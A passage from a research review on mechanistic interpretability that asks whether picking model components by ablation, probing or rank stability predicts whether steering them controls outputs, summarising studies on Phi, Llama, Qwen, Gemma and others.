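Phi had the most consistently late decisions and was the hardest to steer, as the researchers had predicted. But finding a peak in the logit lens involves no perturbation, so it doesn't measure sensitivity. The researchers' ablations come closer to measuring it. Removing the contributions of five late layers together lowered Llama's margin by 4.25 on determinants and 7.09 on integration, and Qwen's by 2.52 on determinants. Each drop was larger than any produced by removing 40 random sets of five layers. The same kind of ablation had almost no effect on Phi and Mistral.

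When sensitivity is measured by ablation, it agrees with control on Llama, where both are high, and on Phi, where both are low. They disagree on Mistral. A researcher who required a large ablation effect would have rejected Mistral's late layers, even though steering there flipped 76% of the wrong minus signs in integration.

Phi is a case of disagreement if sensitivity means how far steering moves the margin. On the held-out determinants, a dose of 3 lowered the margin by an average of 8.0 in Phi and 7.2 in Llama, but it flipped 4% of Phi's errors and 44% of Llama's (counting wrong signs of both kinds). Fewer of Phi's errors flipped because its margins started higher. Its median was 17.8, which makes the minus about 50 million times as probable as the plus, while Llama's was between 5 and 8. In Shafran and Geva's terms, Phi had almost no responsiveness. Steering cut its margins roughly in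 half, and in the initial sample it flipped only the two cases with the smallest margins, 3.5 and 3.75.

The last column of the table shows why a flip rate can overstate control. Subtracting the direction should have favoured plus signs, but on Mistral it also turned 79% of correct plus signs into minuses. The intervention weakened whichever sign the model was about to write, much like closing the gate in the earlier example. Mistral's high flip rate is therefore better evidence of sensitivity than of manipulability. On Gemma and Qwen, the intervention left nearly all plus signs unchanged, correct or not. Llama is a mixed case because none of its 72 correct plus signs changed, but 43% of its wrong ones did.

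Steering did not distinguish wrong minus signs from correct ones in any model. On Llama, it removed 95% of the correct minuses in determinants, so an operator could use the direction to get a plus but not to get the right answer. The flip rates also measure only the sign itself. When models wrote out full solutions at high doses, many of the solutions ended without a readable answer, so the flip rates do not meet the requirement that the text stay coherent.

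### Four proposed reasons

Agarwal and colleagues offer four reasons why locating a decision did not guarantee control over it. The best supported is redundancy. In Phi, about fifteen feed-forward blocks add to the margin, and the two layers chosen for steering account for only 19% of the positive feed-forward contribution on determinants and 26% on integration. Replacing the outputs of all fifteen blocks with their averages lowered the determinant margin by just 1.34.

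Another reason is that some layers oppose each other. Qwen has layers that push towards minus in every context and a later "rescue" layer that pushes back when the model is about to write a plus. Steering was not applied to the rescue layer, which may explain why it worked only partially on Qwen but does not explain the result on Phi.

They also propose that layers acting as stamps, which favour one fixed sign, are easier to remove than amplifiers. Their results fit this poorly, because Llama, which they describe as a pure amplifier, had the highest flip rate in the study.

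The remaining reason is that the sign direction has a larger effect on errors than on correct answers. This is a difference between cases, so it can't explain why models differ. It also fits poorly with the flip rates, since on determinants the intervention changed correct minus signs more often than wrong ones in every model except Phi.

In follow-up work on Phi, the researchers gave large margins as much weight as redundancy, although margins are not on their list. That work was exploratory and used only the initial sample. A researcher could measure both factors before steering at full strength and use them to predict which models will be hard to steer.

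### When two measures of sensitivity disagree

Agarwal and colleagues' results for Phi depend on how one measures sensitivity. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, compares two common measures, gradients and ablation, in transformers small enough to test every component. Each model has 20 components, with four attention heads and one feed-forward block in each of its four layers. Ye trained nine models to reverse lists of three to seven numbers and ten models to sort such lists, then tested the models on longer lists.

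The gradient score was the average size of the gradient of the model's loss with respect to a component's weights. The ablation score was the accuracy lost when the component's average output replaced its actual output. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.72 for reversal and 0.27 for sorting. Across the ten sorting models, it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64.

Ye calls the difference between a component's gradient rank and its ablation rank the Gradient-Causal Gap. "Gradient Bloats" rank at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation, and "Hidden Heroes" rank at least six places lower. Across the ten sorting models, 35 attention heads were Gradient Bloats, 21 of them in the second layer, and 31 were Hidden Heroes, 17 of them in the last layer. Gradients were more than three times as large in the second layer as in the last. A head's layer may therefore raise its gradient score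 regardless of what the head does.

Despite their name, the high-gradient heads (Gradient Bloats) are dispensable only when removed one at a time. In the sorting models, removing one lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing all of a model's Gradient Bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure compares it with the average loss from removing a single head. A typical sorting model had three or four Gradient Bloats, whose separate losses would add up to about 11 points, so the joint loss is closer to four times the sum.

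Even a fourfold excess matters for anyone screening units one at a time. On sorting, removing the two most extreme Gradient Bloats did more damage on average than removing the two most extreme Hidden Heroes (25.4 points against 13.9), although the results varied widely between models. The Gradient Bloats appear to back each other up, so ablating any one of them has little effect. Screening by single ablations would therefore have discarded a group of heads that the model needed and that the gradient had identified.

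Ye did not steer any of these components, so the study can't show whether sensitivity predicts control. We can also infer little from it about attribution patching, because Ye's score uses gradients with respect to weights, not activations, and ignores their sign. The score is closer to a rule for deciding which parts of a network to prune. In a preliminary check on one model, its correlation with activation patching was −0.445.

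### Attention heads that fail to carry a computation

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) selected attention heads by ablation and then tested them for control. Versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered five kinds of question, on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke zeroed each head and scored it by the damage to performance on one kind of question minus the greatest damage on any other kind, so a high score required selectivity as well as sensitivity.

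Quirke then put the selected heads through three further tests:

- decodability, or whether a probe could read the kind of question or the requested operation from the head's activation;
- repair, or whether restoring the head's original activation on the same prompt undid the damage from zeroing it; and
- transfer, or whether patching the head with its activation from a prompt that asked for a different operation made the model carry out that operation.

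A transfer counted as successful only if the other operation's answer overtook the correct one and the effect was larger than that of control patches. Some control patches came from prompts that asked for the same operation, and some came from prompts that had the same answer.

One of Qwen's heads for clock times shows why the controls were necessary. Zeroing the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on time questions and by at most 0.486 on any other kind. Restoring the leading head's activation on the prompt tokens reversed 82% of the damage. Quirke then patched that head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but the control, where the operation stayed the same, raised it by 1.338. The patch had changed something about the prompt in general, and the choice of addition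 had no visible effect.

In Quirke's main table, eight heads or sets of heads passed the repair test on prompt tokens, but none transferred the operation. A Llama head for digit questions repaired all the damage on its own prompt but moved the other answer's log-probability by only 0.001. One of Llama's comparison heads lowered the log-probability by 0.21.

These failures cover only part of the planned comparison, because Quirke ran the full set of transfer controls on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, with 25 questions per type. The test may also be too hard for a single head to pass. Quirke checked this with a function vector, which is known to carry a task from one prompt to another. The vector raised Qwen's success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but it never succeeded when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task.

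In a small transformer trained for the purpose, one of three runs developed an internal state that could override the instruction. Intervening on it raised the success rate from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the best random control. Such an override is therefore possible in principle, and Quirke does not claim that the large models lack such a state. The narrower conclusion is that damage under ablation, even combined with successful repair, did not identify heads that could switch the model from one operation to another.

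### Training one selector for each aim

In all these studies, the selection and the control test differ in more than their aim. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) allows a cleaner comparison. Its method learns a ranking by gradient descent on whatever objective the researcher sets, so the researcher can change only the objective and keep the model, tasks and training procedure the same.

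The method gives each component a score. At every training step it draws a random budget k, the number of components to keep, and converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1:

weight = σ(score + c)

Here σ is the logistic function, and c is whatever number makes the weights add up to k. Each component then outputs a mixture of its own value and its value on a contrasting input:

output = weight × own value + (1 − weight) × value on the other input

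Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. With a budget of 1, c is about −1.11 and the weights are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With a budget of 2, c is about 1.11 and the weights are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. A larger budget raises every weight without changing their order, so the components kept at a small budget are also kept at a larger one. The method takes its name from this nesting. After each step, training adjusts the scores to improve the objective, and the final scores give a single ranking for all budgets.

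Under the standard objective, preservation, the method replaces the components outside the top k with their values on the other input and trains the scores so that the model still gives its original answer. Under the transfer objective, it replaces the top k instead and trains the scores so that the model gives the other input's answer. Preservation is the circuit test from the MIB benchmark. Transfer is closer to manipulability but has the same limits as the benchmark's other track.

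Arora and colleagues trained some rankings to preserve the answer and others to transfer it, then scored both kinds on both tests. On each test, the rankings trained for it did better than the others, both in the size of the margin and in how often the intended answer came out ahead. The researchers call this unsurprising given the training, but it shows that one ranking did not serve both aims equally well.

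For example, suppose a computation has two steps, and either of two interchangeable heads can perform each step. The model keeps its original answer as long as each step has one head with its original activation, and otherwise gives the other input's answer. If a researcher can choose only two heads, the best choice for preserving the original answer is one from each step. Patching those same two heads doesn't change the answer, because the other head in each step still has its original activation. To transfer the other input's answer, the researcher has to patch both heads of one step.

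The details of the objective matter even when the aim is preservation. Matryoshka Attribution leads the MIB leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. A circuit that reproduced the whole model's margin at every size would score about 1, so the selected components must often produce a larger margin than the whole model does. In a separate comparison on ten tasks, training the scores to maximise the margin gave an average CPR of 1.67, while training them on CMD, which penalises any departure from the whole model's margin, gave 0.96. Both versions scored 0.52 on a measure of how often small circuits give the right answer.

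### A gap between reading and control

Some studies select units because a probe can decode a property from them. If steering those units fails, the result shows that a property can be decodable from units without being controllable through them. This is not evidence against sensitivity as a selection criterion, because the studies did not select the units for their effect on the output.

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that distinguish correct medical answers from hallucinated ones, which are fluent but factually wrong. They tested three medical models and one general model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on four sets of medical questions. They recorded each neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and ranked the neurons by how well each one separated the two kinds of answer. A neuron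 could rank highly whether it was more active or less active before hallucinated answers.

Probes trained on these activations had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the model. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would give 0.5. Selecting neurons helped only when the probe used fewer than about 50 of them. With around 300 neurons, random ones did as well as selected ones. In every model, a probe that used 500 random neurons matched or beat one that used the entire layer.

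For steering, the researchers tried the neurons that contributed most to their layer's output, the direction along which activations varied most, and the difference between average activations for hallucinated and correct answers. They derived the directions on one part of the data and tested them on another. The controls were random neurons, unrelated directions and a steering strength of zero. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, none of the methods reliably reduced hallucination, and steering the neurons that contributed most was not meaningfully better than steering random ones.

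The detection results make this failure less surprising. If 500 random neurons predict a coming hallucination as well as the top-ranked ones, the signal is not specific to the top-ranked neurons. Many neurons could carry it because they all receive it from earlier in the network, in which case changing a few of them would not change the source. The contribution score measures the size of what a neuron adds to the residual stream, whether or not later layers respond to it, so it does not measure sensitivity either.

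Quirke found a similar gap in two-step arithmetic. In problems of the form (a ± b) × c, a direction in Qwen's residual stream clearly separated addition from subtraction in the brackets. Quirke added this direction while the model wrote its answer, but the model gave the answer for the other operation in none of 32 trials, either from addition to subtraction or the reverse. The true success rate could still be as high as 11%, so this result rules out strong control but not occasional success. Problems of the form (a ± b) + c gave the same result. However, Quirke had no positive control at the chosen layer, so the operation may be controllable somewhere else.

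Probing can help choose which components to steer. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered attention heads, those chosen by probes did better on average than random ones, though worse than those chosen by patching.

### Poor doses and crude edits

A defender of sensitivity can reply that an intervention may fail because it was too weak or too crude, even if the researcher chose the right unit. The table lists the interventions tried in the studies.

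| Study | Units chosen by | Intervention | Success | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Direct contribution to the margin | Subtract a sign direction at late layers | The other sign takes the lead | Random direction of equal size |
| Quirke, attention heads | Damage when zeroed | Patch from a prompt with another operation | That operation's answer takes the lead | Patches with the same operation or answer |
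| Quirke, two-step arithmetic | Decodability of the operation | Add a direction while the model writes | The model writes the other operation's answer | Same-operation, mixed-label and random directions |
| Vankadaru and colleagues | Contribution to the layer, or separation of correct and hallucinated answers | Steer neurons or directions | Fewer hallucinated answers | Random neurons, unrelated directions, zero dose |

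Phi is the best test of the argument about dose, because Agarwal and colleagues steered it again at a dose of 12, four times the original maximum. Subtracting the sign direction at one layer flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors, and subtracting it at another layer flipped 29 of 40 integration errors. Random directions still had almost no effect, so Phi's sign direction does affect the sign, and the low flip rates in the main experiment are partly due to the dose.

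But the average push on the integration errors was 31.3 logits, more than the largest starting margin in the sample. The researchers describe this as overpowering the model. They also tried a separate dose for each case, calculated from that case's margin and its measured response to steering, but this flipped only 5 of 10 determinant errors and 2 of 6 integration errors.

The objection that the edits are crude is harder to dismiss. The two layers they steered in Phi supply only about a fifth to a quarter of the positive feed-forward contribution, and an intervention fitted to all fifteen layers might do much better. Ernst and colleagues' results give some reason to expect this, since optimising which neurons to steer and how strongly to steer each one raised accuracy without adding neurons. Quirke's patches are crude in another way. They replace a head's whole activation, so they transfer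 everything it carries about the source prompt along with the operation.

An apparent success can also shrink when the edit changes. When Agarwal and colleagues patched one of Llama's late layers with its average activation from correct solutions, 27 of 189 errors flipped. That average mixed solutions with plus and minus signs. When they used only correct solutions with the same sign the model had written, 8 errors flipped.

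The reply weakens the claim that these units can't give control, but it does less to support choosing them by sensitivity. If a researcher can always blame a failure on the dose or the edit, no unit can fail the test. Researchers usually guard against this by fixing the range of doses and the kinds of edit in advance and applying the same ones to the random controls. A researcher who searches for the dose and combination of layers that produce the intended output is already selecting by manipulability.

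## Which kinds of stability predict control

A researcher can use stability to choose units only if units that look stable in testing also give better control later. Few experiments check this directly. Most compare one kind of stability with another outcome, such as the damage from zeroing a unit, so the evidence is better for some kinds of stability than for others.

### Repeatable rankings

Rank stability is the easiest kind to measure, because the researcher only has to run the selection method again. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, tested whether rank stability identifies good methods. The units they study are single rows of the weight matrices in attention and feed-forward blocks. Each row computes a single number in the matrix's output, and zeroing the row removes that number.

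They compared seven ways of ranking rows on five models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. One ranking was random. Three others ranked rows by the size of their weights, by their average activation, and by Wanda, which multiplies the size of the weights by the size of their inputs. Two used attribution methods, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and the last combined those two rankings.

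If a ranking is good, zeroing the bottom rows should do little harm and zeroing the top rows should ruin the model. Eswar and colleagues measured the harm by perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to real text. They measured rank stability by correlating the ranking from 8 text samples with the ranking from 128. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B with 30% of its rows zeroed.

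| Method | Rank correlation | Perplexity, lowest-ranked rows zeroed | Perplexity, highest-ranked rows zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1.40 million |
| Combined attribution | 0.945 | 66 | 1.54 million |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8.32 million |

Wanda and average activation had the most stable rankings, yet removing the rows they marked as dispensable left the model worse than uniform guessing. Guessing uniformly gives a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size, about 128,000 for this model. The same mismatch between stability and performance appeared on Qwen3-8B.

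Eswar and colleagues score each method by the gap between the two perplexities, which puts the least stable method, LRP, first. This score gives too much weight to the last column, where every perplexity is far above the level at which the model stops working. In the column for the lowest-ranked rows, LRP is the worst of the three attribution methods. Low stability is therefore not an advantage in itself, though high stability does not guarantee good results either.

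A ranking may be stable simply because the method uses little information from the data. A row's average activation probably varies little between texts, so eight samples are enough to rank the rows. Ranking by weight size uses no text, so it produces the same ranking every time, but it did much worse than attribution at finding dispensable rows.

Two methods can also choose mostly different units and both work. In a second experiment, Eswar and colleagues used LRP and integrated gradients to make four models refuse more harmful requests. Both methods succeeded, although their top-ranked rows overlapped by only 3% to 6% (rows on both lists as a share of rows on either). On the one model where the researchers tested random rows in the same layers, those rows had much less effect, so the choice of rows still mattered.

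Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found rank stability more useful. The study tested the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on copying a sequence of four words. Huang zeroed each head on half the examples, picked the five with the largest effects, and tested them on the other half. The rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.974. On the second half, zeroing one of the chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads.

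A stable ranking accompanied an effect that held up on new examples of the same task, but it was a less reliable sign that the effect was selective. The selected heads also affected the model's answers to addition problems, and their extra effect on copying was not clearly larger than chance would produce (p = 0.078). When Huang repeated the test with 500 examples, the evidence was weaker (p = 0.274). On a smaller model, DistilGPT2, the selected heads had a clearly larger effect on copying.

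### What the researcher puts in the unit's place

Changing the kind of intervention can overturn a ranking, although in one case the cause was a programming error. Huang checked existing code meant to zero one attention head at a time. GPT-2's attention block joins the outputs of its 12 heads end to end and multiplies them by a matrix, which mixes them. The code zeroed a head-sized slice after the mixing, so it removed part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's.

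The correct method zeroes the head's slice before the mixing. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their top five heads didn't overlap. Because one method was faulty, this result can't show that the heads have unstable effects. But such an error recurs on every sample of data, so a rank stability check would probably have missed it.

Two valid interventions can differ just as sharply in their effects. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons for each question. Zeroing these neurons lowered the margin between the answers by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions barely changed the margin.

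This happens because these neurons have nearly the same activations on every question. Their activations were typically around 2.5 in size and differed from their own average by about 0.12. Zeroing them removes a constant that the model relies on, but patching replaces it with nearly the same value. The gate in the two-unit example behaves the same way when replaced with its average. The neurons' natural values don't distinguish Paris from Stockholm, so patching them from one question to another can't switch the answer. An artificially high or low value might, but Yavuz did not test this.

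Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, measured how much a ranking of a network's connections depends on what replaces their signals. The network is a model of the fruit fly's visual system, which its creators wired according to anatomical maps and trained to estimate motion. It has 604 classes of connection, each linking one type of cell to another, few enough to test them all. Dhawan replaced each connection's signal in three ways: with nothing, with its average on other films, and with its signal from a contrasting film. On average, only five to seven of the top 20 connections were the same for all three replacements.

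An attribution method also has to assume a replacement, so an estimate made for one intervention may not hold for another. In the fly model, first-order estimates designed for zeroing had a rank correlation of only 0.126 with the measured effects of replacing signals with their averages. Estimates designed for that replacement had a correlation of 0.872. The mismatch mattered much less for identifying the most important connections. The AUROC for identifying the true top 20 was 0.933 with the mismatched estimates and 0.970 with the matched ones, although the share of the true top 20 that also ranked in the estimated top 20 rose from 49% to 66%. A researcher can therefore tolerate some mismatch when making a shortlist, but needs matched estimates to know the size of each effect.

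The replacement can also supply the information the researcher meant to remove. Dhawan searched for small sets of connections that could reproduce the model's motion estimates when every other connection carried its average signal from the same film. The search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, typically with four or five connections. Only three of the successful sets contained a route from the light receptors to the output, so the average signals must have carried much of the information about the direction of motion. When Dhawan zeroed the other connections instead, no search succeeded, even with sets of up to 60 connections.

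Even exact measurements of single connections poorly predicted the effect of a group. When Dhawan ranked the 604 connections by their true individual effects and kept only the highest-ranked ones, it typically took 320 to reproduce the motion estimates. The results also varied between separately trained copies of the model. A search for a small set of cell types that would preserve the motion-detecting cells' direction preferences succeeded in 25 of 50 copies. One cell type appeared in all 25 sets, but the other members varied.

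### Self-repair and redundancy

After a researcher ablates a unit, later parts of the network sometimes seem to compensate, and the behaviour partly survives. This effect, called self-repair, makes the ablated unit look less important than it is and suggests that networks contain backups that switch on when something fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating units were already opposing the ablated unit before it was removed.

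Their argument depends on placing all ablations on a single scale. They pair each prompt with one that has the opposite answer, such as a true statement and a false version of it. If a unit's activation is a on the prompt and a′ on its partner, they set it to

activation = (a + a′)/2 + λ × (a − a′)/2

where λ is the dose of the original signal. At λ = 1 the unit keeps its natural value, at λ = −1 it takes its partner's value, and at λ = 0 it sits halfway, so the difference between the two prompts is gone.

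If a is 6 and a′ is 2, the activation is 4 + 2λ. Setting the unit to zero corresponds to λ = −2, which goes further than a complete swap with the partner. If the unit's average over a dataset is 4.5, replacing the activation with this average corresponds to λ = 0.25, which leaves a quarter of the original signal in place. These two ways of ablating the same unit therefore differ greatly in strength.

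Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much later units contributed to the margin as they varied the dose to an earlier one. For most of the later units they tested, the relationship was close to a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the earlier unit, and γ is a constant slope. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the later unit contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 when the earlier signal is removed, and 4 when the researcher reverses it. The same rule holds at every dose, with the later unit opposing the earlier signal in proportion to its strength. Someone who compared only the intact and ablated models would see the later unit change from opposing the answer to supporting it, and might wrongly conclude that a backup had switched on.

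They call a unit with a negative slope a "counterweight" and one with a positive slope a "relay". In four models judging whether statements were true, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Of the 81 later neurons and directions that those one or two neurons could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. On a second task, in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

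Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The predictions explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Since these doses lie between the fitted ones, this mainly shows that the response is smooth. Beyond −1, the response levelled off and the line no longer held. The 81 units are also not a typical sample, because they were chosen for weights that directly promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The results are good evidence that some self-repair is only apparent, but they don't show that all of it is.

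Counterweights make steering weaker but not erratic. If a researcher reduces the earlier signal, the counterweights' opposition shrinks in proportion, which cancels some of the effect. The researcher can allow for this by measuring the slope. Judging a counterweight only by what it does in the intact model is riskier, because its contribution can change sign when the researcher steers an earlier part of the network.

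Redundancy is a different problem, in which several units, or groups of units, can each sustain or change a behaviour on their own. Examples are the fifteen feed-forward blocks behind Phi's sign errors and the attention heads that backed each other up in Ye's sorting models.

Yavuz measured redundancy exhaustively in small groups of neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, using questions that require two facts. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" with "Scar", a model first has to identify the main character as Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched them with their activations from a simpler question that asks only for the intermediate answer, here "Simba". Patching all 12 made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

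A set of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz tested them all. The whole set was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Across all the questions, the smallest such subset had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

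Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of 15 cases with a starting margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a higher one. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the exact split deserves little weight. But the pattern makes sense, because a small margin is easier to overturn, so more combinations can do it. A group can therefore look indispensable on one question and interchangeable on another, even if its neurons work the same way on both.

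Redundancy is often harmless or even helpful to a researcher who wants control, since it offers several places to intervene. It also means that unstable rankings don't necessarily count against a method. Two different lists of top-ranked units may both contain units that work, but researchers can only confirm this by intervening on units from each list.

### The window of usable doses

A dose can be too small to change the behaviour or so large that it breaks the text. Liu proposes a way to predict when a single neuron has a usable range between these limits.

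Let r be the residual stream and v the neuron's output weight vector. A dose t changes the stream to r + tv. Later layers rescale the stream before using it, so its direction affects them far more than its length does. Liu therefore measures the dose by how far it turns the stream towards v.

The original stream and the neuron's output direction are usually almost perpendicular. The added vector tv and the stream r then form the two short sides of a right triangle, and the new stream is the long side. Let g be the ratio of the short sides:

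g = t‖v‖ / ‖r‖ = t / B, where B = ‖r‖ / ‖v‖

Liu calls B the coherence budget. It is the dose at which the neuron's contribution is as long as the stream itself. If the stream has length 100 and the output vector has length 2, the budget is 50. The alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between the new stream and v, is the side along v divided by the long side:

alignment = g / √(1 + g²)

The alignment is 0 with no intervention, 0.71 when the dose equals the budget, and close to 1 at very large doses, when almost nothing of the original stream's direction remains. Liu found that measured alignments matched this curve to two decimal places in six models. This result checks the geometry but does not show that anyone can control the model.

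The theory adds two thresholds. The trigger is the alignment at which the behaviour changes, and the collapse ceiling is the alignment at which the text becomes repetitive or scrambled. Coherent control is possible only if the trigger is below the ceiling.

To estimate the ceiling, Liu raised random neurons to the dose at which the text broke down, then divided that dose by the budget. This ratio, the collapse coefficient, averaged between 1.37 and 1.65 in five Qwen and Llama models. A coefficient of 1.5 gives a ceiling of 1.5/√(1 + 1.5²), or 0.83. The switches from English to Chinese and from addition to multiplication both have triggers near 0.3, well below that ceiling. In Gemma-3-4B the coefficient was 0.31, which gives a ceiling of 0.296, just below 0.3. The table works through both cases with a trigger of 0.3.

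| Dose divided by budget | Alignment | Collapse coefficient 1.5 | Collapse coefficient 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | Behaviour unchanged | Behaviour unchanged |
| 0.31 | 0.296 | Behaviour unchanged | Text collapses |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | Coherent control | Text has collapsed |
| 1 | 0.71 | Coherent control | Text has collapsed |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | Text collapses | Text has collapsed |

The largest usable dose is nearly five times the smallest with the higher coefficient, but there is no usable dose with the lower one. That second result depends on the difference between 0.296 and 0.3, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. Liu also did not measure a trigger for language or arithmetic on Gemma. The calculation illustrates the theory, but it doesn't establish that no neuron could switch Gemma's language.

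Gemma has another obstacle to setting a neuron's activation. It rescales the feed-forward block's output before adding it to the residual stream, which limits how much a single neuron can contribute. In the Llama and Qwen models, by contrast, setting a neuron's activation has the same effect as adding its output vector directly to the stream. Liu set four Gemma neurons to values up to 80 in either direction, and the alignment never exceeded 0.19. Adding the same vectors directly to the stream raised it to about 0.9. Testing only direct addition would therefore overestimate what setting a neuron can do in Gemma.

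The language and arithmetic neurons had wide windows between trigger and ceiling in the models where Liu found them. The language neuron in Qwen3-4B had a trigger of 0.32 and a ceiling of 0.84. The arithmetic neuron in Llama-3.1-8B had a trigger between 0.3 and 0.4 and the same ceiling. Ten random neurons from each layer, given similar budgets, never produced the target behaviour. The model's text stayed coherent in these tests, so a broken model does not explain the failures.

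The trigger also depends on how much text the researcher reads. The language neuron changed the first word at alignments of 0.3 or more, but at 0.20, Chinese typically appeared only after 96 tokens. The arithmetic neuron never produced the multiplied answer before the eighth token at any dose. A researcher who checked only the next token would find the language neuron and miss the arithmetic one.

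Liu acknowledges that the rule is close to a definition, because coherent control means that the behaviour changes before the text breaks. The theory is informative only if it can predict the two thresholds, and so far it predicts collapse better than control. The collapse threshold, or budget, can be calculated from the weights and one ordinary run of the model, while the control threshold, or trigger, is estimated from similar behaviours.

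Liu tested such predictions on 15 new refusal-related neurons in five models. The predicted ceilings differed from the measured ones by 0.14 on average. The predictions of whether each neuron had a usable window were correct for 11 of the 15. Always predicting that a neuron had one would have been correct for 10, so this result is very weak evidence that the theory can pick out controllable neurons.

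The test was also lenient in one respect. Liu decided beforehand that a neuron with no effect at any coherent dose would go in a separate category and not count against the theory, even if the theory predicted that it would work. Liu, who works at the security company Palo Alto Networks, is the study's only author, so independent replication would add a good deal.

### Why small doses can miss a controller

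The window theory offers one explanation for attribution's poor performance at large doses. Suppose a dose t changes the margin by

αt + ½βt²

where α is the gradient and β measures the curvature. If α is 0 and β is 4, a dose of 0.1 changes the margin by 0.02 and a dose of 1 changes it by 2. A gradient ranking would put this unit last, although a usable dose has a large effect.

Liu reports two neurons that fit this description. The language neuron's gradient ranked in the bottom few percent, yet intervening on it switched the language for every test prompt. The arithmetic neuron ranked last by gradient and first by curvature in a pool of 61 neurons. But curvature was no better than the gradient as a general way to select neurons. In a scan of 200 neurons in a Qwen model, several with high curvature had no effect on arithmetic when Liu intervened on them.

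In a comparison on refusals, a gradient ranking found none of four known controlling neurons, while Liu's alternative method found all four. This is a reason not to rely on gradients alone, but it is not a fair test of every attribution method. Liu tested only the gradient for the next token, not integrated gradients, which also account for effects beyond very small doses. Liu also used the alternative method to find most of the study's controlling neurons, which may have given that method an advantage.

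### New wording and new questions

Stability across contexts seems the most relevant kind for using an intervention on new inputs, but its value depends heavily on how those inputs differ from the old ones. Yavuz's two experiments show this, because both groups of neurons were stable when the wording changed but only one group could switch an answer.

| | Capital questions | Two-fact questions |
|---|---|---|
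| Main intervention | Zeroing | Patching from the simpler question |
| Reduction in margin on the original question | 27% | 152% to 189% |
| Correlation of subset effects after rephrasing | 0.96 to 1.00 | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| Reduction in margin on different questions | 24% | 9% to 18% |
| Effect of natural values from another question | Almost none | Switched the answer in 28 of 32 cases |

A reduction of more than 100% means that the preferred answer changed. The correlation compares the effects of all the subsets of 12 neurons before and after rephrasing. It was about equally high for both groups, so a researcher could not have used it to tell which group could switch the answer. The stability of the effect across different questions would have been misleading, because it was higher for the neurons that carried nothing specific to the question.

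The two experiments differ in model, task and intervention, so they are not a controlled comparison. They also used small models, at most 11 questions per model for the two-fact task, and one random group per question. Still, they clearly show that an effect can be stable without giving control over the answer. The neurons in the capital task had a consistent effect because their activations were nearly constant, which also left nothing useful to transfer.

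Weak transfer to other questions is useful when the goal is to change only what a model answers about *The Lion King*. But intervening on these neurons would not make the model stop at the intermediate answer on two-fact questions in general, because that requires an effect that transfers. Even on the original questions, part of the effect was general disruption. Patching in activations from an unrelated two-fact question also lowered the margin by about 85% to 92%.

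Liu's language and arithmetic neurons were tested in harder contexts, where the prompt called for something other than the intended output. Intervening on the language neuron still produced Chinese when the prompt instructed the model to answer only in English, and intervening on the arithmetic neuron still produced multiplication when the prompt contained worked examples of addition. These results are a good sign for manipulability. But these neurons switch the model between a few broad modes, and neurons that do this reliably may not be typical of those that affect finer details.

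Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, looked for wording that would make steering fail. They tested four ways of constructing steering vectors on five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. Each vector was meant to make a model answer yes-or-no questions in keeping with one of six traits, such as conscientiousness. They used three automatic methods to alter each question by swapping in synonyms, misspelling words or replacing words with another model's suggestions, trying to keep the meaning while making the steered model less likely to give the intended answer.

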